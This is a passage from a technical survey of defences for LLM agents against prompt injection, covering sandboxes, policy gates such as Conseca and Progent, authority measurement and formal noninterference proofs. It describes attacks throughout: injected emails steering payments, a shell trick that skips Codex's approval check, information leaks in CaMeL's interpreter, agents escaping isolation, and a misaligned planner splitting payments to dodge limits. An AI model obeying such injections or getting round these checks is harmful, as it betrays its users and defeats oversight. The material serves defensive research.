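| Sandbox for commands | On by default | The user turns it on |
| Where commands can write | The current workspace by default | The working folder by default, once the sandbox is on |
| Network access for commands | Off by default; the user can turn it on and limit it to chosen domains | The user chooses the domains, once the sandbox is on |
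| Keeping secret files unreadable | The user lists the files | The user adds to a short list of blocked folders |

OpenAI's *Permissions* describes three built-in profiles for Codex: read-only access, write access to the workspace, and full access without local sandbox limits. Users can also define their own. When Codex needs to exceed its limits, it asks the user by default, but a setting can send eligible requests to a reviewer agent instead.

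Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands, but Anthropic says it doesn't cover the rest of a session, including built-in tools, hooks (scripts that run automatically at certain points) and MCP servers (programs that give the agent extra tools). To put these behind the same boundary, the user has to run all of Claude Code inside a container or Anthropic's sandbox program. On Linux, the sandbox also depends on extra packages, and one of its protections, a filter that blocks a type of local connection between programs, is optional. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs the commands without it.

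Read access is usually broader than write access. According to documentation from October 2025, Anthropic let sandboxed commands read almost the whole computer by default. A hijacked agent could then read a key from an unrelated project, and the network rules would have to stop it from sending the key out. Codex blocks network access by default, which should stop leaks like the one in which Claude Code sent a developer's keys out through an address lookup. That default would also have blocked the request that deleted PocketOS's database, but a developer who regularly manages a hosting service through the agent would probably have allowed connections to that service.

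In either sandbox, the model can still follow a malicious instruction and change any file in the workspace, including code that the developer later runs outside the sandbox with all her own permissions. Reviewing the changes before running them is therefore part of the protection. OpenAI also says it uses centrally managed settings, network rules and logs for Codex within the company. A firm with many developers would benefit from doing the same, because otherwise an exception that one developer makes for convenience can expose everyone's code.

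Browser agents are harder to divide because a browser automatically adds the user's login cookies to requests. It works like a credential proxy that doesn't check whether the user wanted the request, so an agent in her normal browser can act on every site where she is logged in. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on one issue in GitLab, a site for software projects. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, but do nothing else in GitLab or the rest of her browser session.

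A policy gate can't easily enforce this if its only input is a click at some position on the screen. The same paper describes ceLLMate, a sandbox that checks the browser's requests to websites instead, because a request to post a comment looks different from one to delete a project. The sites' developers have to supply information about what their requests mean. Without such a sandbox, a user can give the agent a separate browser profile and log in there only to the site that the task needs.

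## Can the parts and their permissions be worked out systematically?

So far, the office assistant's developer has divided it by judgement, which can miss connections such as a bank sending login codes by email. For conventional programs, researchers have spent more than twenty years building tools that work out the division from the code, but few developers use them. Lefeuvre, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2024) reviewed 211 research efforts and 61 divided systems in mainstream use in *SoK*, and found that the mainstream systems still rely mostly on manual separation. Even so, some of the methods are useful for agents.

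### Marking what is privileged

Brumley and Song (2004), in *Privtrans*, built a tool that splits a C program into an unprivileged part and a monitor, as in OpenSSH. The programmer marks a few variables or functions as privileged, such as the variable that holds a private key. The tool does most of the rest:

1. It follows the marks through the code. If a privileged value could end up in another variable on any path through the program, that variable gets a mark too.
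2. It finds every function call that involves something marked and replaces it with a request to the monitor.
3. When the program runs, the monitor checks each request against its policy and makes the call.
4. If the result is privileged, the monitor keeps it and returns a random number that stands for it.

For example, the network tool `ping` needs root privileges to open a raw socket, a connection for sending its own kind of packet. After Privtrans splits the program, the monitor opens the socket and gives `ping` only a number. To change a setting on the socket, `ping` sends the number back with its request. The Dual LLM pattern uses opaque variables in much the same way, but to hide dangerous text rather than a valuable socket.

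| Program | Lines of code | Marks by the programmer | Calls changed by the tool | Slowdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| chfn | 745 | 1 | 12 | Not reported |
| chsh | 640 | 1 | 13 | Not reported |
| ping | 2,299 | 1 | 31 | 46% |
| thttpd, a web server | 21,925 | 4 | 13 | 6% |
| OpenSSH | 98,590 | 2 | 42 | Not reported |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 211,675 | 2 | 7 | 15% |

For OpenSSH, two marks produced a division similar to the one that Provos and colleagues had made by hand. In the three cases that Brumley and Song timed, finding where to put the marks took between 20 minutes and two hours. Testing usually reveals a forgotten mark, because the unprivileged part fails on an operation it has no permission to perform.

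The programmer still has to write many of the monitor's rules. Brumley and Song suggest generating some of them from the order in which the code makes its privileged calls. But if a call is inside a loop, such a rule lets an attacker repeat it forever. Their tool also doesn't fully track pointers, which are variables that hold the address of other data. Liu, Tan and Jaeger later worked on that problem in *PtrSplit*.

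### Finding the best place to cut

Privtrans produces one division without looking for a better one. *Program-mandering* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2019) presents the PM toolchain, which searches for the best division.

Suppose a web server has one function that reads the password file, one that compares a visitor's password with it, and one that replies to the visitor. If the developer cuts after the first function, the whole password file crosses to the unprivileged side. If she cuts after the second, only a yes or no crosses, but more code can read the file. PM turns this kind of choice into an integer program, a type of optimisation problem whose unknowns are whole numbers. In simplified form:

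```
For each function f, choose
    x_f = 1  (sensitive part)   or   x_f = 0  (the rest)

Minimise    the information that crosses the cut
such that   calls across the cut      <= a limit
            code in the sensitive part <= a limit
            x_f = 1 for every function the programmer marked
```

The user picks which quantity to minimise and sets limits on the others. The solution also shows where the program needs declassification. In the web server, the comparison needs it, because its result reveals something about the password file. On a set of real programs, with moderate guidance from the user, PM found divisions that balanced security and speed better than those of an earlier tool.

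PM can't split a function, according to the reading notes *2019 CCS* (2020). That matters when one function does both unprivileged and privileged work, such as asking the user for a passphrase and then loading the private key. *Fine-grained Program Partitioning for Security* (Huang, Jaeger and Tan, 2021) presents a way to split such functions automatically. The privileged part may also be small. By the paper's count, only 4 of the 975 functions in OpenSSH's client program had to be on the privileged side to protect the private key file.

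Lefeuvre and colleagues conclude that more automated tools capture less of what a program means and are worse at preventing confused deputies. For example, a tool that tracks data flow can detect that a value reaches the payment function, but not that the firm has no reason to pay the recipient.

### What fails to carry over

Privtrans looks for privileged calls in the source code, but an agent's controlling code may have only one, the line that runs whichever tool the model has picked. Marking that line would make every tool privileged all the time, so it wouldn't help divide them. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that an agent has no fixed program to analyse, because in effect it writes a new one for each task.

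The right privileges also depend on what the user means. After the agent in the GitLab example posts its comment, the user might ask it to summarize the same issue. The agent should then lose its write access. Christodorescu and colleagues note that clearing the agent's context and working out the permissions again would be secure, but the agent would forget what it had learned.

Finally, nobody can trace a mark through a model's weights the way Privtrans traces one through code. As with taint labels, everything the model writes after reading one privileged document would therefore have to be marked as privileged.

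In designs such as CaMeL, the model writes its plan as a program, so there is again some code to analyse. But that code exists only after the user makes a request, which is too late to decide which compartments to build.

### The office assistant as a graph

The developer knows in advance which tools, data stores and model sessions the agent has, and which of them are connected. She can draw these as a graph, with an arrow from A to B if text from A can influence what B does. She treats each model session as a single point that passes on everything it reads. An arrow is "checked" if conventional code limits what can pass, for instance to a supplier from the firm's list and an amount up to 200. She then starts at each untrusted source, follows the unchecked arrows, and lists every consequential tool she reaches.

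The office assistant has two untrusted sources, the inbox and the shared files, and two consequential tools, sending email and making payments. In the undivided assistant, one model reads both sources and can use both tools, so there is an unchecked path from source to tool in all four pairs.

One way to divide it is by application:

```
inbox         -> mail model    -> send email
shared files  -> file model
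                 payment model -> pay

mail model    => payment model    (checked: supplier, amount)
all 3 models <-> shared memory
```

The count is still four, even though this division looks much safer. Text from the inbox can go through the mail model into the shared memory, and from there to the payment model and the payment tool. The shared memory also connects the other pairs that the division was supposed to separate. If each compartment has its own memory, the only pair left is the inbox and sending email.

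The developer could instead divide the assistant into a reader, which sees both sources but has no consequential tools, and an actor, which has both tools but gets only typed messages from the reader. If the reader and actor have separate memories, no unchecked path is left from the sources to the tools.

The count also has to be weighed against the work that the assistant can no longer do. Suppose the employee makes 66 requests in a typical week (the numbers are invented for the example):

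| Request | Times a week | Divided by application | Reader and actor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay an invoice that came by email | 5 | Works | Works |
| Tell a supplier that the firm has paid | 5 | Works | Works |
| Answer a question in an email | 40 | Works | Fails |
| Email a colleague a summary of a shared file | 5 | Fails | Fails |
| Answer an email using a shared file | 10 | Fails | Fails |
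| Do everything on a shared to-do list | 1 | Fails | Fails |
| **Requests that fail** | | **16 (24%)** | **56 (85%)** |
| **Unchecked pairs** | | **1** | **0** |

The reader and actor get the best count, but the employee would probably stop using them. Dividing by application and dealing with the remaining pair separately makes more sense. For example, code could start a new mail session for each email the assistant answers, show that session only that email's conversation, and let it write only to people already in the conversation. A stranger could then no longer use an email to extract the bank's messages. The assistant would lose a few abilities, such as forwarding an email to somebody new, but it could still do most of the week's work.

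All pairs have equal weight in the count, although a path to the bank account is worse than a path to the outbox. All checks also have equal weight, although the check on payments would let through a false amount of 190. If the developer forgets an arrow, such as the one for the bank's login codes arriving in the inbox, the count will be too low.

With four tools, she can compare the options by hand. Ten tools can be grouped into compartments in 115,975 ways, so a larger agent would need an automated search, perhaps using an integer program like PM's that minimises failed requests and allows no unchecked path to a payment. The difficulty would be getting the list of requests. A firm can make one for an invoice assistant from last month's work, but nobody has such a list for a general-purpose agent.

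### Rules for one task at a time

Even in a well-divided assistant, the payment compartment can pay any supplier at any time, when the current request may concern only the print shop. Some systems therefore have a language model write narrower rules for each request, and a policy gate enforces them.

Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) propose such a system, called Conseca, in *Contextual Agent Security*. Its rule-writing model receives the user's request, the tools' documentation and any context the developer trusts, such as file names and colleagues' addresses. It is never given the contents of emails, so an injection there can't change the rules. For each tool, the model writes whether the agent may use it, what the arguments must look like, and a human-readable reason.

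In one of Tsai and Bagdasarian's examples, Alice asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. The resulting rules forbid deleting email and allow sending it only from Alice, to an address at work.com, with "urgent" in the subject. The reason given for the sending rule is that the recipient must be on the list of work users, but the rule accepts any address at work.com. Someone who approved the rules by reading the reasons would miss the difference. Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts to make sure the rules match the reasons.

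They tested a prototype with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, on 20 office tasks. The agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks with no rules, 12.0 with Conseca, 12.2 with a fixed rule against deleting anything, and none with a fixed rule against any change. Conseca's advantage over the rule against deletion is therefore in security, but the evidence for that is weak because it comes from one planted email, which asked the agent to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except the one in which the user had told the agent to do what urgent emails asked.

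That exception is the familiar problem of having to plan before reading the data. If a user asks the agent to do whatever her manager's email says, the rule writer doesn't yet know which actions the email will require, and so has to allow too much or too little.

### Rules that change during the task

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, let the rules change as the agent learns more. For the print shop's invoice, the rules might look like this, in simplified notation:

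```
allow   read_email    when sender = "billing@print-shop.example"
allow   pay_invoice   when supplier = "print-shop" and amount <= 200
forbid  send_email    when recipient is not in the address book
```

Conventional code checks every tool call against the rules. It applies "forbid" rules first and blocks anything that no rule allows. By default, the agent receives an explanation when a call is blocked and can try another way.

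A model writes the first rules from the user's request alone. After each tool call, a model decides whether the rules might need to change, without seeing the tool's result. If they might, a model reads the result and proposes new rules. Because an attacker may have written that result, Progent compares the proposal with the old rules before it takes effect:

```
new rules only narrow the old ones if
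    every call that the new rules allow, the old rules also allow
```

There are too many possible calls to check one by one, so Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. The solver looks for a call that the new rules allow and the old ones block. If the payment limit drops from 200 to 90, no such call exists, and the change takes effect automatically. If the limit rises to 900, a payment of 500 would be newly allowed, so the change needs approval. An injection can still fool the model into proposing wider rules, but they won't take effect without approval.

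Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o both to run the agent and to write the rules. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, another benchmark of prompt injection, the rates were 70.3% and 3.9%. Utility stayed about the same. Without later changes to the rules, the rate on AgentDojo fell to 2.5%. The method is a finer version of making the model give up unneeded tools before it reads anything, because the rules also limit the arguments passed to each tool.

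In these main tests, the system approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The solver's check therefore blocked nothing, and the 1.0% reflects how well GPT-4o writes rules, not how much the check adds. When a person reviewed the first rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the changes were expansions, so a real user might have few questions to answer. Progent's developers ran all these tests.

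### A model that writes its own limits

Progent lets a language model write the rules for a language model. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes this approach because malicious tool results may lead Progent to relax its constraints. The solver's check is a good safeguard if whoever approves the expansions is paying attention, but it offers no protection when approval is automatic.

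Changes that need no approval also carry a risk. Suppose the first rules let the assistant pay any supplier, and a thief uses a malicious invoice to make the model narrow them to his own company. This change takes effect automatically because it only removes permissions. The assistant could already pay the thief, but now the rules also stop it from paying the honest supplier.

The solver compares new rules only with old ones, so it can't detect whether the first set was sound. An unintentional mistake in that set may last for the whole task. Progent can ask the user to review the first rules, with the usual risk that users stop reading what they approve.

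It is safer for a person to write a few permanent limits that no model can change, such as a ban on payments to anyone outside the supplier list. Progent supports such limits and applies them before the rules for the task. A firm should write them as "forbid" rules, because under Progent's published algorithm a permanent "allow" rule also takes precedence, and the rules for a task can't narrow it. With these limits in place, a badly written task rule can still waste the employee's time or let the assistant pay the wrong supplier, but it can't let the assistant pay anyone outside the list.

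### Measuring what an agent can really do

Rules and diagrams describe what an agent should be able to do, but the agent may have another way to get the same result. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, preprint, September 2026) measures what is possible in practice. It starts with a list of outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the workspace, and looks for the smallest groups of participants that can bring about each one together. A participant can be a person, an agent or a reviewing model.

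Take the outcome "the print shop receives 90". If the assistant has no access to the bank, no group that includes only the assistant can bring it about. If it can pay freely, the assistant is enough by itself. If the owner has to approve each payment, the smallest group is the assistant and the owner. Two measures summarise the results for all the outcomes:

- System Authority is the share of the listed outcomes that the system can bring about.
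- Authority Separation is the average size of the smallest group, over the outcomes that are possible.

Chen and colleagues applied these measures to 13 configurations of three coding agents, using a list of 599 outcomes. In Codex's "Ask for approval" mode, the agent could bring about 318 outcomes alone and 279 with the user's approval, and the other 2 were impossible. System Authority is therefore 597 ÷ 599 = 0.997, and Authority Separation is (318 × 1 + 279 × 2) ÷ 597 = 1.467.

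| Configuration | Possible outcomes | System Authority | Authority Separation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex, Ask for approval | 597 | 0.997 | 1.467 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, Build | 537 | 0.896 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, Plan | 537 | 0.896 | 1.000 |
| Gemini CLI, Default | 552 | 0.922 | 1.857 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo | 552 | 0.922 | 1.013 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo with model review | 552 | 0.922 | 1.993 |

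Codex's Full Access mode adds only two outcomes. The important change is that the agent no longer needs anybody's approval for the other 279.

OpenCode's Plan mode blocks the normal file-editing tool, but the agent can still edit the same files through shell commands, so the restriction removes none of the 537 possible outcomes. A developer who drew OpenCode's graph from the names of its modes would leave out this route, which is the most important arrow. Gemini CLI's Plan mode also removes the shell, which reduces the number of possible outcomes from 552 to 76.

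The team also found ways around some approval rules. Codex normally recognises a command that forces the deletion of a file, and may send it for review. But an agent could open a shell and then type the command into it, where Codex didn't check again. Codex's sandbox still protected files outside the workspace. OpenCode had a similar gap but no sandbox, so its agent could delete files outside the workspace without the user's approval. Chen and colleagues reported these findings to both developers on 25 September 2026.

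### When another agent adds no protection

Adding an agent can either replicate authority or separate it. If the office assistant gets a second payment agent with the same access to the bank, either agent can pay alone. The smallest group that can make a payment still has one member, so Authority Separation doesn't change. Chen and colleagues call this authority replication. Codex's spawned assistants are an example, since each inherits the main assistant's permissions. If the new agent instead has to approve the first one's payments, authority is separated and the smallest group grows to two.

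Replication can make the assistant less safe. Suppose a malicious invoice has a 1% chance of taking over each agent that reads it. If the agents fail independently, the chances of a false payment are:

```
one payment agent            1%
two, either can pay          1 - 0.99 × 0.99 = 1.99%
two, both must agree         0.01 × 0.01     = 0.01%
```

The last figure depends heavily on the two agents being fooled independently. If any wording that fools one also fools the other, as may happen with two sessions of the same model, the chance is 1% again.

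Authority Separation counts every reviewer as one participant, however careless or easily fooled. This is why Gemini CLI's Yolo mode, which almost never asks the user, scores higher with a model reviewer based on Conseca (1.993) than the Default mode, in which the user confirms most actions (1.857). The scores don't show which setup would stop more attacks.

Chen and colleagues also give every outcome the same weight and measure whether it is possible, not how likely it is. If they missed a way to bring about an outcome, the true System Authority could be higher than they report, and some outcomes might require fewer participants. The results apply to particular versions of the three products, and no outside team seems to have repeated the measurements yet.

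The office assistant's developer could do a small version of this test after drawing her graph. She would list the ten or twenty outcomes the firm fears most, such as a payment to a new account, and try to cause each one from inside every compartment with any tool available there. For example, she would ask the bank for a login code from the mail compartment and see whether it arrives in the inbox.

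## What can be guaranteed about a separated agent?

A developer can find gaps in the office assistant's division by trying to cause every feared outcome, but needs a proof to show that no gaps remain. The proof starts with an exact statement of what an attacker must not be able to change.

### Noninterference

Noninterference means that one part of a system's input has no effect on one part of its output. For an agent, the useful version concerns untrusted text and privileged actions. If the user's request stays the same, changing the untrusted text must not change the privileged actions:

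```
A(r, u) = the privileged actions for request r and untrusted text u

noninterference:   A(r, u) = A(r, v)   for every r, u and v
```

Other trusted data, such as the firm's supplier list, also has to stay the same in the comparison.

A language model can answer the same text in different ways, so two runs may differ even without an attack. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, therefore compare probabilities. If the assistant pays the print shop in 98% of runs with one set of emails, it must do so in 98% of runs with any other set. They make an exception for runs that don't finish, including runs stopped by a security check. Suppose 10% of runs fail to finish with a genuine email and 20% with a malicious one. The chance of any particular payment may then differ by up to 20 percentage points. The property therefore still holds even if an attacker can stop the assistant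 from paying at all by triggering a check.

### Which tools run, and with what arguments

A weaker guarantee covers only which tools run and in what order. For the print shop's invoice, it would ensure that the assistant makes exactly one payment, but the money could still go to a thief. The full definition also covers the tools' arguments, such as the account number and the amount.

Some systems offer only the weaker guarantee. According to *SPA*, an earlier system called f-secure has a proof that attackers can't compromise its sequence of steps, but doesn't check the arguments of every tool call. *PlanGuard* (2026), a defence with an isolated planner, can confirm that paying a bill is the right action but not that the account number is correct.

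| Design | Which tools run | With what arguments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed plan without branches | Meets the definition | Fails for any value taken from untrusted text |
| Fixed plan with branches | Limits the attacker to the planned branches | Fails for any value taken from untrusted text |
| Typed messages that the planner reads | Limits the attacker to the possible messages | Limits the attacker to values that fit the type |
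| Policy gate with fixed rules | Limits the attacker to calls that the rules allow | Limits the attacker to values that the rules allow |
| Policy gate that checks taint labels, with no exceptions | Meets the definition, apart from blocked calls | Meets the definition, apart from blocked calls |

How much a fixed plan limits the attacker depends on how many branches it has and how they are arranged. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, plans for operating a computer had 39.7 branches on average, compared with 3.7 for AgentDojo's tasks. Forty yes-or-no branches in a row allow up to 2^40 paths, or about a trillion, while forty in a single nested chain allow only 41, which a developer could read through.

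In the worst case, a fixed plan provides no protection. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL without its policies on a task in which the user asks the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. The planner wrote a program with an option for each tool, so whoever wrote the file could choose the agent's actions.

Typed messages limit the attacker to the messages the type allows. If the office assistant's quarantined model can name one of 30 suppliers and a whole-number amount from 1 to 200, there are 6,000 possible messages. The developer could run the planner several times on each and check what it does. Free text allows too many possible messages to test this way. Testing every typed message still wouldn't catch a false amount, because 190 is a valid amount even when the real bill is 90.

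A gate that checks labels can meet the full definition by refusing every privileged call that depends on untrusted text, but exceptions weaken this guarantee. Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori, whose planner may decide in advance to treat certain untrusted data as trusted. In AgentDojo's bank setting, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The proof doesn't rule this out, because the planner had made an exception for the file. Without exceptions, the gate would also refuse such payments when the file is legitimate. With one model, Qwen3.7-plus, removing the exceptions lowered utility from 75% to 62.5%, but the size of the drop is uncertain because there were only 48 runs in each condition.

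### When noninterference is too strict

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, considers the version of noninterference that protects secrets. It requires that nothing an attacker receives depends on the user's private data. An assistant that shares its user's availability with anyone who asks would violate this requirement, even though the user wants it to answer.

Dongol's alternative, relative security, compares the real agent with an imaginary one that follows the same plan under the same gate but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is secure if, whenever an attacker can use an injection to tell two secrets apart, he could also tell them apart by sending the imaginary agent some ordinary message. The calendar assistant passes this test, but it would fail if an injection made it add a password-reset code to its reply, because no ordinary message would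 have got the code.

Dongol gives a computer-checked proof that a gate can make any fixed plan secure in this sense. As soon as the model first reads untrusted text, the gate must permanently withdraw every tool that an injection could call. Withdrawing them one step later isn't enough, since an injected call could come in between. The result covers the content of the attacker's messages but not their timing. It also assumes that each injection triggers a single call and that the model doesn't use a secret to decide when to obey.

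Gates that let the agent use a tool after reading untrusted text are harder to design correctly. If the employee approves "the next email", an email prompted by an injection can use up her approval before the planned one is sent. If she approves the exact text, the agent can send only that text. Even then, an attacker who can measure when the email arrives may learn whether a secret is identical to the approved text.

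Dongol also points out a weakness in the definition. Suppose an agent tells anyone whether a guess at a four-digit code is right. Any two codes can be distinguished by guessing one of them. The definition therefore allows an injection that reveals the whole code, although an ordinary guess usually rules out just one of the 10,000 possibilities. A stricter version requires that the ordinary messages used in the comparison don't depend on the secret.

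Relative security also covers only leaks. It does not rule out a payment to a thief if the payment reveals nothing private, so the office assistant would need a separate guarantee for its payments.

### What the proofs assume

Any guarantee about a separated agent rests on assumptions like these:

- The user's request is trustworthy.
- The conventional code is correct.
- The isolation holds.
- The privileged model pursues the user's aim.

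The request isn't trustworthy if the employee pastes a supplier's message into it. It is also untrustworthy if another agent wrote it after reading outside text, which is how the attack by Peters-Gill and colleagues reached a privileged model. Anything else the planner trusts is also untrustworthy if it can contain outside text. Dongol gives the example of a calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders.

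Isolation requires more than separate processes. Dongol's proofs require every tool call and every read of untrusted text to pass through the gate. Starting a new session must clear everything the model retained, including memory. Showing a reply to the user must have no effect that the attacker can see, so the reply can't load an image from the attacker's server. An agent with a browser outside the gate's control does not meet these conditions.

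Isolation can also fail in practice. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that in July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations escaped their isolation and compromised systems at Hugging Face and OpenAI. It describes containment as particularly difficult when it depends on large, general-purpose services.

### Bugs in the trusted code

Garby and colleagues found leaks in CaMeL's interpreter, the code that is supposed to track labels. One uses a trick that researchers have known for decades. In this version, the bank balance is secret and happens to be above 10,000:

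```
tmp  = True
rich = True
if balance > 10000:
    tmp = False        # depends on a secret, so tmp becomes secret
if tmp:
    rich = False       # doesn't run, so rich keeps its public label
if rich:
    send_email(...)    # allowed, because rich counts as public
```

If the balance is lower, the fourth assignment does run, and the program sends no email. The recipient therefore learns whether the balance is above 10,000, although the interpreter detected no secret flowing into the email. An outsider normally couldn't put these lines into the plan, because CaMeL's planner doesn't read untrusted text. The flaw matters if the planner makes a mistake or has read an attacker's text after all, the cases where labels should provide a second defence.

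Another leak comes from the ordinary Python code that reruns the planner after a failure. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal the answer to one yes-or-no question about it. Fourteen such answers are enough to identify a four-digit code, since 2^14 is 16,384 and there are only 10,000 possible codes.

A machine-checked proof rules out these kinds of leaks in Garby and colleagues' interpreter. But a developer can still mislabel an inbox or write a bad policy, and the code that sends prompts to the model is unverified.

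Such bugs become more dangerous as models get better at finding them. In 2025, Guo and colleagues reported that AI systems had found and patched previously unknown flaws in real software during a competition run by DARPA, a US defence research agency. This year Help Net Security described Claude Mythos 5.2 as even better at finding bugs. An attacker who took over OpenSSH's child process had to supply his own exploit for the monitor, but a few sentences in an email might be enough to make a capable model in a hijacked agent search for flaws in the code that confines it.

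Defenders can use the same models to check their code before release. Guo and colleagues expected attackers to gain more in the short term, but defenders have a good chance with a small gate, because its developer can examine all of it and perhaps prove it correct. That is far harder for a browser or a general-purpose operating system. Their chances also depend on how much trusted code each compartment can reach. A quarantined model that can only return a typed message has little to attack besides the code that reads the message, whereas one that runs shell commands can attack the operating system directly.

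### When the planner is the problem

Noninterference concerns whether an agent's actions change when the untrusted text changes, not whether the actions are right. A planner that pays a thief regardless of what the emails contain satisfies the definition. No one has reported that an outsider's text caused the PocketOS deletion, so that agent could have satisfied the definition and still deleted the database.

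An outside attacker needs a path from untrusted text to a privileged action, and separation can cut that path. This doesn't prevent the planner's own mistakes, because the planner already has the privileges. But those mistakes don't deliberately exploit gaps in the rules, so a simple rule, such as blocking payments to unknown payees, will catch many of them.

A misaligned planner, one that pursues a goal other than the user's, also has the privileges from the start and might look for gaps in the rules. For example, it could split a payment of 900 into five payments of 180 to get around the office assistant's limit of 200.

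Narrow privileges and policy gates block a forbidden payment whatever caused it, so they help against honest mistakes and misalignment, while hiding emails from the planner does not. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* takes this approach and makes no assumption about whether the model is misaligned. If the model may be misaligned, the rules have to hold even when it tries to get around them. A limit on each payment should therefore come with a limit on the weekly total, so that the model can't evade it by making many small payments.

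Labels can also constrain a bad planner. Garby and colleagues' theorem holds for any program the model writes, including a harmful one. However, Randori's planner can mark untrusted data as trusted, which a misaligned planner could abuse. A firm worried about misalignment should let only a person or fixed code do this.

### Why two copies of a model may fail together

Suppose a developer has one model read each invoice and another check the result, and each misses 5% of malicious invoices. The chance that both miss the same one depends on *c*, the correlation between their failures:

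```
P(both fail) = p² + c × p × (1 − p)      with p = 0.05

c = 0      independent         0.25%
c = 0.1                        0.7%
c = 0.5                        2.6%
c = 1      fully correlated    5%
```

Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly triples the risk. Two sessions of the same model have the same weights, so a text that fools one is likely to fool the other, though different prompts may help somewhat.

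Using two different models should lower the correlation between their failures, but an attacker can write a separate passage for each. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites research in which attacks optimised separately for a model and its guard got past both together. The developer can estimate the correlation by running both models on the same attacks. With 400 attacks, she should expect both models to fail on the same attack once if their failures are independent and 20 times if they are fully correlated.

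Weaknesses shared between models are a problem for designs in which one model checks another. The Dual LLM pattern doesn't need its two models to fail independently, because it assumes that the attacker controls the quarantined model. The privileged model may have the same weakness, but the attacker's text never reaches it. Passing free-text hints between the two models would weaken this protection.

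Conventional code usually fails for different reasons than a model, so it makes a better second check. But conventional safeguards can also fail together. For example, two containers on one computer rely on the same operating system, so a single bug there could compromise both.

### Proving the parts separately

Guo and colleagues call for provable defences for hybrid systems. One way to build them is compositional verification, in which researchers prove properties of the model and the conventional software separately, then show that these properties together protect the whole agent.

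Dongol's work has a theorem of this form. In simplified terms, it combines two conditions:

1. On the agent's side, the model can depart from the plan only by requesting certain tools, and only after it has read untrusted text.
2. On the gate's side, once the agent has read untrusted text, the gate refuses all requests for those tools until a fresh session starts.

If both conditions hold, no injected request succeeds, and the agent meets the definition of relative security. A developer who replaces the gate needs to prove only the second condition again.

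The first condition limits what the model can do even if it behaves badly, and the interpreter that runs the plan can enforce that limit. The proof therefore doesn't require any analysis of the model's weights, but for the same reason it can't show that the plan is a good one.

Proving that would require a specification of what the model should do. The developer can write one for a gate, because each request in each situation has a correct answer. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that no such specification exists for a model that decides which actions to allow. If the employee asks the assistant to pay this week's invoices, it is unclear whether she means to include one dated last week that arrived today. A formal policy would have to settle every such case the way she would, and the paper notes that nobody can directly check whether a formal policy and a natural-language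 request always agree.

A measured success rate can't replace the missing specification. A model that makes the right decision on 99% of test inputs may do worse on inputs an attacker chooses, so combining that figure with a proof about the gate doesn't guarantee the agent's security. Christodorescu and colleagues warn that attackers can exploit the remaining 1%, and they think a provable defence that relies on a probabilistic component may be impossible.

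### How far benchmark results carry over

A perfect benchmark score can be weak evidence that an agent protects the arguments of its tool calls. Garby and colleagues sorted the 144 pairs of task and attack in AgentDojo's bank setting. In 97 of them (67%), the attack needs steps that a plan for the user's task would never contain, so planning in advance should be enough to stop it. Only the other 47 pairs test the agent's other protections. With two of its three models, Randori resisted the attack in all 47 pairs, in three runs of each. Repeated runs of one pair aren't independent, so the 95% confidence interval still includes a true failure rate of up to 7.6%.

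Some of AgentDojo's attacks are also unrealistic. *Indirect Prompt Injections* gives an example in which the injection replaces the bill that the user wants to pay, whereas a careful attacker would leave the bill readable and add the injection to it. No agent can complete the task without the bill, however well it handles the attack, so the measured utility under attack is too low.

Real systems also have side effects that a simulation may lack. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes this point about test environments in which a language model imitates the tools. The leak from Claude Code, for example, went through an address lookup, which a simulated network might not include.

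The web is probably the hardest setting to generalise to. AgentDojo's tools have clear meanings, such as sending an email, but the effect of a click depends on where it lands. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, separated agents kept at most 57% of frontier models' performance on OSWorld, and they had no policies to protect the arguments of their actions. Files and databases raise a different problem because they keep what an agent writes, so an attacker's record may cause harm weeks later. AgentDojo scores each pair of task and attack separately.

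Few tests of separated agents use attackers who know the defence. Some defences, especially those that restrict what the agent can do, still protected against the adaptive attacks of Ma and colleagues, but the attacker in those tests didn't know which defence the agent had. *Learning to Inject* (2026) presents an attack trained by reinforcement learning but excludes designs such as CaMeL, which plan before reading, from its threat model. Good results against these two attacks therefore don't show how such designs would fare against someone who studies them.

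People who did study them found weaknesses. The fake cookie banners in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* came from an attacker who could roughly predict the plan. Garby and colleagues found the label leaks by examining CaMeL's interpreter. Neither attack required a new instruction to reach the planner.

Before connecting the office assistant to the firm's bank, its developer could commission a similar test. She would give the testers the source code, the policies and a list of the suppliers, and let them send emails to a real mailbox connected to a dummy account. They should try to change the payee, change the amount and trigger extra payments, and keep going after the first failure.
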